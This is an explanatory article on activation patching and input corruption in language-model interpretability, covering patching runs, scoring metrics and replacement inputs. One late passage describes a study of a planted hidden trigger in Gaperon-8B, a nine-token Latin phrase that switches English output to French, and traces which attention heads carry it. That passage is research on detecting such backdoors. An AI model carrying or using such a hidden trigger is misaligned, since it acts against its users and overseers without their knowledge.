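# Inference tracing and input abstraction: attributing a language model's output to its layers and tokens

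## What the two methods do

Inference tracing and input abstraction are methods for finding out what inside a language model produced a given output. Inference tracing follows a single run of the model, recording its internal states and replacing some of them to see which layers and positions in the text carry the answer. In input abstraction, a researcher changes the prompt by replacing a specific detail with something vaguer (noise, a blank, a placeholder) or with a contrasting case, such as another name, and checks whether the answer changes. Most traces use both methods, because the replacement states usually come from a run on an altered prompt.

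The two methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers design the training process, but training sets the model's parameters, often billions of them, and nobody chooses the procedure the model uses to answer a question. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) hope that working out this procedure will let people monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and predict what a model will do in untested situations.

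### From a prompt to a probability

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a paragraph, the software repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Tracing normally covers one of these steps, in which the model predicts a single next token from a given prompt.

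Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the same outline describes both them and the older GPT-2 models used in much of this research. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, by looking it up in a table of embeddings. GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. Newer models encode the position in the attention step instead (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

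From then on the model keeps one vector for each token position and passes all of them up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to each vector, the output of an attention block and the output of an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small network of its own). In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

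Here h(l) is the vector at a given position after layer l, a(l) is what attention added there and m(l) is what the MLP added. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and every component's contribution. The equation, like those in most papers, leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector as it enters each block and again before the output. Because of this step, a component's effect on the final scores depends somewhat on what the others contributed.

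Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It has several heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one (it "attends" most to the positions with the largest weights), then computes a weighted sum of transformed copies of the vectors at all these positions. The MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two multiplications are called neurons.

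At the end, the model multiplies the last position's vector by one more matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio between their probabilities. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, that token is e², or about 7.4, times as probable, regardless of the other logits.

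In this design, information flows only from left to right and from lower layers to higher ones. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the vector at "Space" cannot contain information from "Needle" at any layer. The model makes its prediction at the last position, so whatever it computes about the Space Needle at the words "Space Needle" has to reach "downtown" through attention. The direction of flow matters for tracing because anyone who replaces one vector knows in advance that the change can only affect vectors in higher layers, at the same position or to its right.

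A component here is any part of the model whose output a researcher can record and replace: a layer, a head, an MLP, a neuron, or a feature (a direction in a vector that seems to stand for one concept). Some of these units have little to recommend them beyond convenience. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations appear to stretch across layers.

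### Reading a state versus changing it

The easiest way to study an internal state is to look at it, often with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the vector at one layer. If the probe does well on fresh examples, the vector contains the information, but the model may not use it. For example, if a network copies a number into a unit whose outgoing connections all have weight zero, a probe on that unit will score perfectly even though the unit has no effect on the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, plays no part in producing the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) also warns that a highly accurate probe is evidence of a correlation.

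Changing an internal state can show how the network uses it, whereas a probe can only show what information it contains. Geiger, Lu and their co-authors explain this with a network that adds three numbers. To test whether one internal state holds the sum of the first two, a researcher can run the network on 1, 2, 3 but replace that state with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6. If it does hold the sum, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A network that worked in some other way would be unlikely to produce 12 by chance, since the correct answers to the two problems are 6 and 15. A match across all pairs of inputs would establish that the state acts as the sum.

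Experiments that change only the prompt are also interventions, and they establish causes. If changing "Space Needle" to another landmark changes the answer, then the answer depended on the landmark. Tracing shows where in the model the landmark affects the answer, which prompt experiments alone do not.

### The clean, corrupted and patched runs

A basic trace takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) lay out plainly in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. With the Space Needle prompt, whose expected answer is "Seattle", they go like this:

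- In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researcher saves its internal states.
- In the corrupted run, the model processes the prompt after the researcher has spoiled or replaced the words "Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
- In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites its state with the one saved from the clean run. Everything downstream then computes as usual from the mixture.

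The corrupted prompt needs the same number of tokens as the original, or the positions will not line up. Writing P for the probability of the clean prompt's answer in each run, two subtractions give the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(patched) − P(corrupted)

The total effect is how much damage the corruption did. The indirect effect is how much of the damage one restored state repaired. Suppose an invented model with 12 layers gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.80 on the clean prompt and 0.10 on the corrupted one. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. Restoring five different states, one at a time, might give these figures:

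| State restored | P(patched) | Indirect effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The", layer 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0% |
| "Needle", layer 6 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 50% |
| "Needle", layer 7 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 60% |
| "in", layer 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1% |
| "downtown", layer 12 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 100% |

Two of these rows were certain before anyone ran the model. "The" comes before the words that changed, so its state is identical in the clean and corrupted runs, and swapping it does nothing. The model computes its prediction entirely from the last position's vector at the top layer, so restoring that one restores everything. The informative rows are the ones in between, where the state at "Needle" repairs half the damage or more and the state at "in" repairs almost none. (With a corrupted run that had only dropped to 0.75, there would have been little damage to repair and nothing much to learn from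 any row.)

The indirect effects add up to more than the total. Even the two "Needle" rows come to 0.77. This is normal because the state at layer 7 is largely the state at layer 6 with a little added, so the two carry much the same information, and restoring either one brings it back. The percentages are therefore not shares of the total.

The example used restoring, which puts clean states into a corrupted run. Breaking does the reverse by putting corrupted states into the clean run to see the answer lost. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes restoring as a test of which states are sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and breaking as a test of which are necessary to keep it. The paper stresses that neither result implies the other. For instance, if an answer needs two components at once, restoring only one may not bring the answer back,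 while breaking either one is enough to lose it.

A trace can detect only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of what to change in the prompt determines what the trace can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both prompts are in English, mention a landmark and call for a place. The parts of the model that process these shared features will be in much the same state in both runs, so patching them will have no effect, however much the answer depends on them.

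### Recalling a fact and picking a name

Two small tasks recur throughout the research. One is completing the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, Seattle, so the model has to supply it from what it learned in training. Meng and colleagues treat each such fact as a subject (Space Needle), a relation (its location) and an object (Seattle), and their traces pointed mostly to MLPs in the middle layers.

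In the other task, the answer appears in the prompt. "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this indirect object identification, and a simple rule solves it: give the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the task in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Yet the right name's average probability was only 49%, with the rest going to other continuations.

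The natural way to corrupt this prompt is to change the second "John" to "Mary", as Zhang and Nanda do. The sentence is still ordinary, but the correct answer becomes "John". A counterfactual prompt is an ordinary prompt like this one that differs from the original only in the detail that decides the answer.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and arrived at a circuit, meaning a set of components that together carry out a behaviour. It has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Papers identify a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer. In the order in which the information flows:

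- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. A pair of induction heads, with help from heads that copy information from one token to the next, does a similar job by a longer route.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for subject) act at the final word, "to". They attend mainly to the second "John" and pass on what they find there, which makes the heads above them attend less to "John". They carry both the name itself and the position where it first appeared, and the position matters more.
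- Name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also act at "to". They attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to into the output.
- Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) attend in the same way but write in the opposite direction, lowering the score of the name.

Wang and colleagues tested the copying directly rather than inferring it from attention patterns alone. They took the vector for a name early in the model, put it through a name mover's matrices as though the head were attending only to that name, and checked whether the same name was among the top five output tokens. This happened more than 95% of the time for name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. It is less clear why a model has heads that work against the right answer. The team speculates that these heads limit the penalty in training for confident mistakes. The remaining class, the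 backup name movers, takes over when the ordinary ones are disabled.

This account covers only attention heads because the team did not trace the MLPs in any detail, though they found that removing every MLP after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. GPT-2 small is also tiny by present standards. Researchers still return to the name task, partly because they can compare their results with a detailed earlier answer. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), for example, traces the task one prompt at a time with a method that uses a single run and no patching. It finds that several languages share components, but the signals those components pass differ from language to language.

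### Where the methods and their names come from

The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from statistics, where the standard example is medical. Judea Pearl's 2001 paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* considers a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that comes through the aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug from a patient but giving them the same amount of aspirin they would have taken if treated. Any change in their condition is the indirect effect. Nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient, so in medicine this effect usually has to be estimated under extra assumptions.

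In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) observed that a researcher can run the same neural network on two versions of a prompt and copy the activation of a neuron or an attention head from one run into the other. They used this to study gender bias in GPT-2. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. This isn't a difference in probability, so it helps to check a paper's formula before comparing its effects with those in other papers. The sign convention can also differ. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the indirect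 effect as the result of the unaltered run minus that of the altered one, so a component whose loss hurts the answer gets a positive score.

Mueller and colleagues credit the 2020 work with popularising an approach that began to appear around 2017 and 2018, when probing was the usual way to study language models. The adding network in the paper by Geiger, Lu and their co-authors belongs to a parallel line of work. They call the swap an "interchange intervention", a technique they credit to a 2020 paper by Geiger and others, and use it to test whether a network follows a particular human-written algorithm. In 2022, Meng and colleagues applied the mediation approach to factual recall. They corrupted the subject with random noise, restored clean states one at a time, and named the procedure causal tracing.

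Researchers use many names for nearly the same operation, and "inference tracing" and "input abstraction" are not standard terms. For inference tracing, they use "activation patching", "causal tracing", "interchange intervention", "resample ablation" or "causal mediation analysis". Heimersheim and Nanda advise against "causal tracing" because some people use it for any restoring of clean states and others only for the version with random noise. For input abstraction, researchers use "corruption", "perturbation", "counterfactual prompts" or "ablation". *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses "input ablation" for the crudest version, which removes some tokens and measures how much the output changes.

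Causal abstraction and circuit tracing have similar names but are different from these two methods. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful summary of a complicated network, and it does not involve making a prompt vaguer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to describe patching, mediation analysis and causal tracing in a single mathematical language. *Circuit Tracing*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, follows the computation through a "replacement model", which swaps the original MLPs for more interpretable parts trained to imitate them.

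## Choosing the output to explain and the score

To measure how much a patch changed a model's output, a researcher has to reduce a list of probabilities, often 50,000 or more, to one score. The researcher must choose which tokens to include and how to combine their probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the score as an afterthought, because a poor one can change what a patching result seems to mean.

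### Why this answer and not another

Asking why a language model produced a particular word can be too broad a question, because the word may have to meet several requirements at once. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from". The next word should be a verb ending in "-ing" that describes something dogs do and people want stopped. Methods that explained "barking" on its own usually gave the most weight to "from", which explains only the "-ing" ending. Yin and Neubig asked why the model produced "barking" rather than a particular alternative. The most important word in the prompt was "dog" when the alternative was "crying", and "stop" when it was "walking".

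They also tested sentences in which a known earlier word determines the grammar, such as "Katherine can't help herself". Contrastive explanations generally identified that word more reliably than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the word was further back in the sentence.

The choice of wrong answer matters in the same way when tracing. In the name task, a component that raises both names in the sentence equally has no effect on "why Mary rather than John", but it has a large effect on "why Mary rather than Alice" if Alice isn't in the prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that using a random name changes the task. Researchers usually take the correct answer to the corrupted prompt as the wrong answer, because the corrupted run favours it.

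The choice is harder when a model fails on a real task, because nobody has written a matching prompt. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied failures of small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks. They chose the first token that left a correct path as the wrong token, and required an alternative that put the model back on a correct path when substituted. They also required the wrong token's logit to be more than 1 higher, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable as the alternative, partly because numerical rounding can shift logits by about 0.5. Most failures had no pair of tokens that met these requirements. The share that did was 17.0% on long agent tasks and 40.7% in mathematics.

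### Three scores for one patch

The simplest score is the probability of the right answer, which the previous section used to work out indirect effects.

The second is the logit difference (LD), the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. Researchers usually rescale its change:

normalised effect = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)]

A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that restores the full clean difference scores 1. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

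The third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a run's whole distribution lies from the clean one:

D(run) = sum over all tokens t of P(t, clean) × ln[P(t, clean) / P(t, run)]

It is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. The effect of a patch is D(corrupted) − D(patched).

Take the invented model from the previous section again, with the patch at "Needle" in layer 6. Suppose the corrupted prompt names the Eiffel Tower, and the model has only three possible next tokens:

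| | Clean | Corrupted | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(Seattle) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| P(Paris) | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.325 |
| P(Portland) | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| LD, Seattle − Paris | 3.69 | −2.14 | 0.33 |
| LD, Seattle − Portland | 1.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence from clean | 0 | 1.82 | 0.36 |

(The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so ln(0.80/0.02) gives 3.69.)

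The patch repaired 50% of the damage when measured by probability, as before, and (0.33 + 2.14) / (3.69 + 2.14), or 42%, when measured by logit difference against Paris. It closed 80% of the gap when measured by KL divergence. All three figures are correct, and they differ because each score measures a different aspect of the patch's effect.

With Portland as the wrong answer, the same patch scores 0 because it made Seattle and Portland more probable by the same factor. A state that carried only "a city in the Pacific Northwest" would produce this result.

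Dividing by a small number can distort a score. Zhang and Nanda found this in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, when they used a score from earlier work on arithmetic. The score divides the increase in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run, which was often tiny, so it exaggerated the differences between layers. The normalised logit difference has the same problem when the clean and corrupted runs have nearly the same logit difference.

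### The same patches under different scores in GPT-2

For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Kinkakuji Temple. They restored MLP outputs over windows of five layers and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. The last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with noise instead of swapping it for the other prompt's subject, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

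Meng and colleagues used probabilities to reach their well-known conclusion that the model recalls a fact while processing the subject's last token. With the logit difference as the score, the last token stands out much less, though this doesn't rule out their conclusion.

The shape of the softmax function probably explains part of the gap. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 27% to 73%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%. A score based on probability therefore exaggerates the effect of patches when the answer is already fairly likely and barely registers their effect when it is still very unlikely.

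Zhang and Nanda also restored single attention heads in the name task, after changing the second "John" to "Mary". They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. Using either logit difference or KL divergence, they detected both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which work against the right answer. Using probability, they missed 11.10 because its effect was −0.022 and the cut-off was −0.027 (the mean was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015).

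The corrupted run had already pushed the right answer's average probability down to 0.03. Probability can't fall below zero, so no head could score lower than −0.03. If restoring a head lowers the answer's logit by 2, the probability falls from 0.03 to 0.004, an effect of −0.026, which just misses the cut-off. Restoring a head that raises the logit by 2 increases the probability to 0.19, an effect of +0.16. The second head looks six times as important, even though both change the logit by the same amount.

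A stronger corruption made this worse. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and probability detected neither negative head, though logit difference still detected both. Noise left the answer's probability at about 0.13, high enough for probability to detect both heads. Breaking should also leave more room for the probability to change, since it starts from the clean run, where the answer's probability was about 0.48, and spoiling a harmful head can raise it.

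### What each score picks up

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference and generally advise against probability. Besides the floor on probability, they point out that the subtraction removes effects shared by both answers. For example, the model may need a head that raises the logit of every name equally to produce a name at all, but that head doesn't help it choose between Mary and John. The head's contribution cancels out of logit(Mary) − logit(John), whereas it would raise both the probability and the raw logit of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda add that logits suit transformers because components add their outputs together. A head that always lowers a repeated name's logit by 1 changes the difference by 1 whatever the other components did, but its effect on the probability depends on the logits those components produced.

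But the subtraction can make a patch that only damages the model appear to help, because the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high score and the damage can lower it. In the example above, a patch that left all three cities equally probable would bring the Seattle–Paris difference to 0. Its normalised effect would be 2.14 / 5.83, or 37%, not far below the useful patch's 42%.

Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the two answers separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this for Qwen3-4B by reporting normalised log-probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers beside the logit difference. In *Test, then Route* (2026), Thavarasa and Sukumar instead used a filter when studying rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They counted an answer as flipped only if the two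 permitted words still had a combined probability of at least 0.30. With this filter, patching in random vectors flipped only about 2% of answers.

KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer to compare with the right one, which helps when a behaviour has no obvious alternative. It also registers changes that a two-token difference misses, such as a patch that shifts probability from both "Mary" and "John" to "the". But it also registers every change to the distribution that is unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

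A score based on distance from the full model also penalises a circuit for outperforming that model. A circuit that includes the helpful heads but omits the negative ones can have a larger logit difference than the full model, and a researcher may mistake this for a complete explanation. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures in MIB. One rewards a circuit for performing the task, and the other measures its distance from the full model in either direction.

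Probability shows how likely the model is to produce the answer, and it needs no comparison token. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, reports both probabilities and logits. Logits reveal components that demote an option, an effect that can be impossible to see in the probabilities once softmax has squeezed several options to nearly 0. Log probability is a compromise that shows changes near 0 but flattens out as the probability approaches 1.

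Counting how often the top answer changes is a cruder measure. If five components contribute equally to an answer, the count may give all the credit to whichever one changes the top answer, or none to any of them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) prefers the fractional fall in logit difference for measuring how well a patch works. Heimersheim and Nanda still find accuracy useful for confirming a finished circuit, where the goal may be simply to get the right answer. They recommend computing several scores, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trust the logit difference most when the scores disagree.

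### Long answers and several right answers

Many answers take more than one token. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the first token cannot distinguish 35 from 30. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, met this problem with models that read values off bar charts. They fed each candidate answer to the model token by token (a procedure known as teacher forcing) and added up the log-probabilities:

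S(answer) = sum over its tokens of ln P(token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens)

The margin M is S for the original chart's answer minus S for the altered chart's answer, and the patching score is (M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted)). This extends the normalised logit difference to whole answers. In one test, a bar's height was changed by one tick. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, restoring the image tokens around the bar's changed top scored 0.783 on average, against 0.328 for its unchanged body. Scores outside 0 to 1 were left unchanged, and a check found no example with a denominator close to zero.

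KL divergence can also be used for longer outputs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. Scoring the next token at each step shows local effects, while scoring the distribution over the whole sequence can show whether a patch disturbs how the tokens fit together.

Other prompts have many right answers. After "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", any two-digit number above 45 is correct. Zhang and Nanda's probability score adds up the probabilities of all the valid years, and their logit difference is the sum of the logits for later years minus the sum for earlier ones. There are 54 later years and 45 earlier ones, so adding a constant to every logit would change this difference without changing any probability. Subtracting the average logits instead of the sums would avoid this.

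Scoring every token in a passage also risks letting one common type of token distort the result. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, disturbed the early or late layers of five models and measured how accurately they predicted the token three places ahead in maths solutions and Wikipedia text. In all five, the early layers seemed to matter more for maths. But the maths solutions contained many more standalone space tokens. Disturbing the late layers made the models usually guess a lone space, which raised accuracy on the maths spaces from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. In the three models whose results the team split by token type, leaving out whitespace reversed the effect.

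### Margins for decisions

Recent studies use the same kind of subtraction for decisions. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models answer "walk", although the car has to be at the car wash. The score is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the tempting wrong answer. The researchers replaced the model's state at the final token with one from a prompt that stated the requirement.

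The researchers had decided beforehand that a repair must move the gap by more than 1 when the requirement applied, and that the same patch must move it by no more than 1 when the requirement did not apply. In Qwen3-14B, the patch moved the gap by +6.4 when the requirement applied, multiplying the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600, and by −0.84 when it did not. In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch moved the gap by −0.07 when the requirement applied.

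With more than two options, the margin can compare one choice with its strongest rival. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, let models pick one of four answers or pay to consult an expert. Digits 1 to 4 stood for the answers and 5 for the expert:

m = ln P(5) − the largest of ln P(1), ln P(2), ln P(3) and ln P(4)

The model asks for help when the margin m is above 0. A move from −8 to −2 doesn't change what the model does, so You et al. report the change in how often the model asked for help alongside the change in m. The strongest rival to the help token can change from run to run, so a shift in m does not always concern the same pair of tokens. The team treated a decision as valid only if the five digits held at least half of the probability. In 18 of 36 patching comparisons, swapping states in both directions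 moved m significantly the way they had predicted.

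## Choosing what replaces the original input

After settling on an answer and a score, the researcher has to decide what to put in place of the original words. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) points out that there is no straightforward way to define the absence of part of an input. The model needs some vector at every position, so anyone who takes a word out must either put something in its place or close the gap, and both can affect the output in their own right. The common replacements remove different things:

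| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves | What the researcher can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the embeddings of "Space Needle" | Most of what the model can read from the two words, including that they name a landmark | The other words, every position and a faint trace of the original | Where does the model hold anything about the subject that helps it answer? |
| Deletion: "The is in downtown" | The words and their positions | The other words, shifted to the left | Does the answer change if the words are not there at all? |
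| Untrained blank, such as a vector of zeros | The words | Every position, with a blank that may mean something to the model | The same, provided the model treats the blank as empty |
| Trained absence vector | The words | Every position, and the fact that something is missing | What does the model predict when it doesn't know these words? |
| Matched swap: "Eiffel Tower" | Which landmark it is | That it is a landmark | Where does the model hold the difference between the two landmarks? |
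| Unrelated random names: "Alice and Bob", then "Carol" | Which names appear, and which one repeats | The sentence pattern, and that it mentions people | Where does the model handle anything about the original names? |
| Neutral placeholder: "The old building" | Which landmark it is, without naming a rival | The rough kind of thing | Does the answer need the detail or only the general kind? |

### Noise, blanks and trained absence

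Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each number in the subject's embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They used ten random draws per prompt. Across 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL normally completed correctly, the noise cut the right answer's average probability from 27.0% to 8.47%.

As a rough estimate, if every number in an embedding has the same spread, the noised vector is about √(1 + 3²), or 3.2, times as long as an ordinary one, so it resembles no token from the model's training. Yet its cosine similarity to the original (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) is still about 1/3.2, or 0.32, whereas two random directions in GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions would typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of 0. So the noise heavily obscures the word but doesn't fully erase it.

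Replacing words with blanks has a similar problem. One possible blank is the padding token, which software uses to bring texts to equal length. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) warns that training never adjusts this token's embedding, so it could lie close to a real word's embedding and carry that word's meaning. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) tested models that classify the sentiment of a sentence and found that replacing words with zeros made punctuation and the word "to" look important. A token reserved for unknown words was also a poor baseline. The paper instead averaged over many plausible substitutes for each word.

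Another remedy is to teach the model what a gap means. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built an 8-billion-parameter model called Steerling-8B that learns by filling in hidden tokens. During training, a special mask token randomly takes the place of other tokens, sometimes a few and sometimes nearly all of them, and the model has to reconstruct the originals. It therefore learns a vector for "no information at this position", and the importance of token i for an output y has a plain definition:

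importance(i) = logit of y on the full prompt − logit of y with token i masked

The team argues that this difference is meaningful only if training included prompts with such gaps. Otherwise it may reflect how the model responds to a kind of input absent from its training. Ordinary next-token training rarely includes such prompts, so researchers can't use this method on GPT-2 or most other language models. Even when a model has been trained with masks, masking a word removes only the information that the model can't infer from the other words. If a researcher masks "Space" alone, the model may well infer it from "Needle".

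### Swaps, random names and placeholders

The remaining replacements use real words. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for such tests, recommends replacements that suit the context and keep the text natural. In one example, the template describes Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, FL, and the replacements are "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA" and "doctor". The software can also draw a new first name at random from a list of common ones, so that the result doesn't depend on the choice of "Sarah".

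Replacing a word with another natural word can still make the prompt implausible. For example, changing only the city puts Dave in "Seattle, FL". *Finding Structure in Language Models* distinguishes two ways of drawing a substitute. The first takes the rest of the prompt into account, so it would draw only towns in Florida. This keeps the prompt plausible, but the substitute still carries some of the original information, here the state. The second ignores the rest of the prompt, which removes that information but produces some odd combinations.

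In the name task, changing the second "John" to "Mary" keeps both names in the prompt but reverses which one repeats. A trace with this swap picks up only the components that help distinguish the repeated name from the other. Replacing the names with three random, unrelated ones removes both the original names and the repetition, so the trace can pick up any component that handles either kind of information.

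A neutral placeholder removes a detail without suggesting another answer. If changing "The Space Needle" to "The old building" makes "Seattle" much less likely, the prediction depended on the name, not just on the sentence being about a building.

Researchers can also keep every token and change only the order. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) did this as a control in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a hidden trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model continue English text in French. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens, the effects of all 128 attention heads they had examined in the early layers fell to nearly zero, so the heads' contribution depends on token order as well as on which tokens are present. Reordering the phrase's three whole words mattered less, as the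 trigger still worked about 96% of the time in four of the five other orders.

Noise and placeholders don't supply the wrong answer needed to compute the logit difference. To compare noise with swaps, Zhang and Nanda had to take the wrong answer from the swapped prompt.

### Noise against token swaps

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swaps on factual recall, using the 145 pairs of prompts described earlier. Each prompt in a pair served once as the clean one and once as the corrupted one. They restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effects rose to a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL's 48 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with swaps. They also tried other window sizes, and the peak was always 2 to 5 times as high with noise as with swaps.

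Part of this gap may arise because the two methods remove different information. A swap removes only which landmark it is, so restoring a clean state can add back only that. Noise may also remove the fact that it is a landmark, in which case the same clean state restores both. If so, the higher peak under noise correctly measures the effect of restoring more information.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model off-distribution, meaning that its layers receive inputs unlike any from training and its normal mechanisms break down. They looked for signs of this in the name task, using GPT-2 small and 500 prompts. On clean prompts, the name movers (the heads that copy a name into the output) gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they attended in the same way, with the two names' roles exchanged. Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention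 between the names, with 0.26 on the right one and 0.21 on the other.

The split alone is weak evidence, because a model without information about which name was repeated should favour neither. A stronger test is to restore the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This should repair the answer. After a swap, it brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04, where 1 is full recovery. After noise, the difference reached only 0.49, and the name movers' attention stayed abnormal. Zhang and Nanda think noise also reached the name movers by other routes, so correcting one of their inputs was not enough.

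With noise, restoring head 0.10 also appeared to harm the answer when measured by probability or KL divergence, which did not happen with swaps. This head is one of the duplicate token heads and normally helps with the task. It is in the first layer, where it reads the noised embedding directly, and the noise largely stopped it from attending to the first "John".

The two methods disagreed again on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17". The swap changes the 45 to 01, which makes almost any later year acceptable. When results were scored by KL divergence, swapping identified four helpful heads in GPT-2 small (6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1), all of which earlier studies had found. Noise missed 8.11 and identified four others.

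But swaps sometimes localize effects more sharply than noise does. Zhang and Nanda traced arithmetic problems in GPT-J, such as adding two numbers up to 250. For addition and subtraction, swaps concentrated the effects in particular MLP layers up to 4 times as strongly as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. So no fixed correction would convert a noise result into a swap result.

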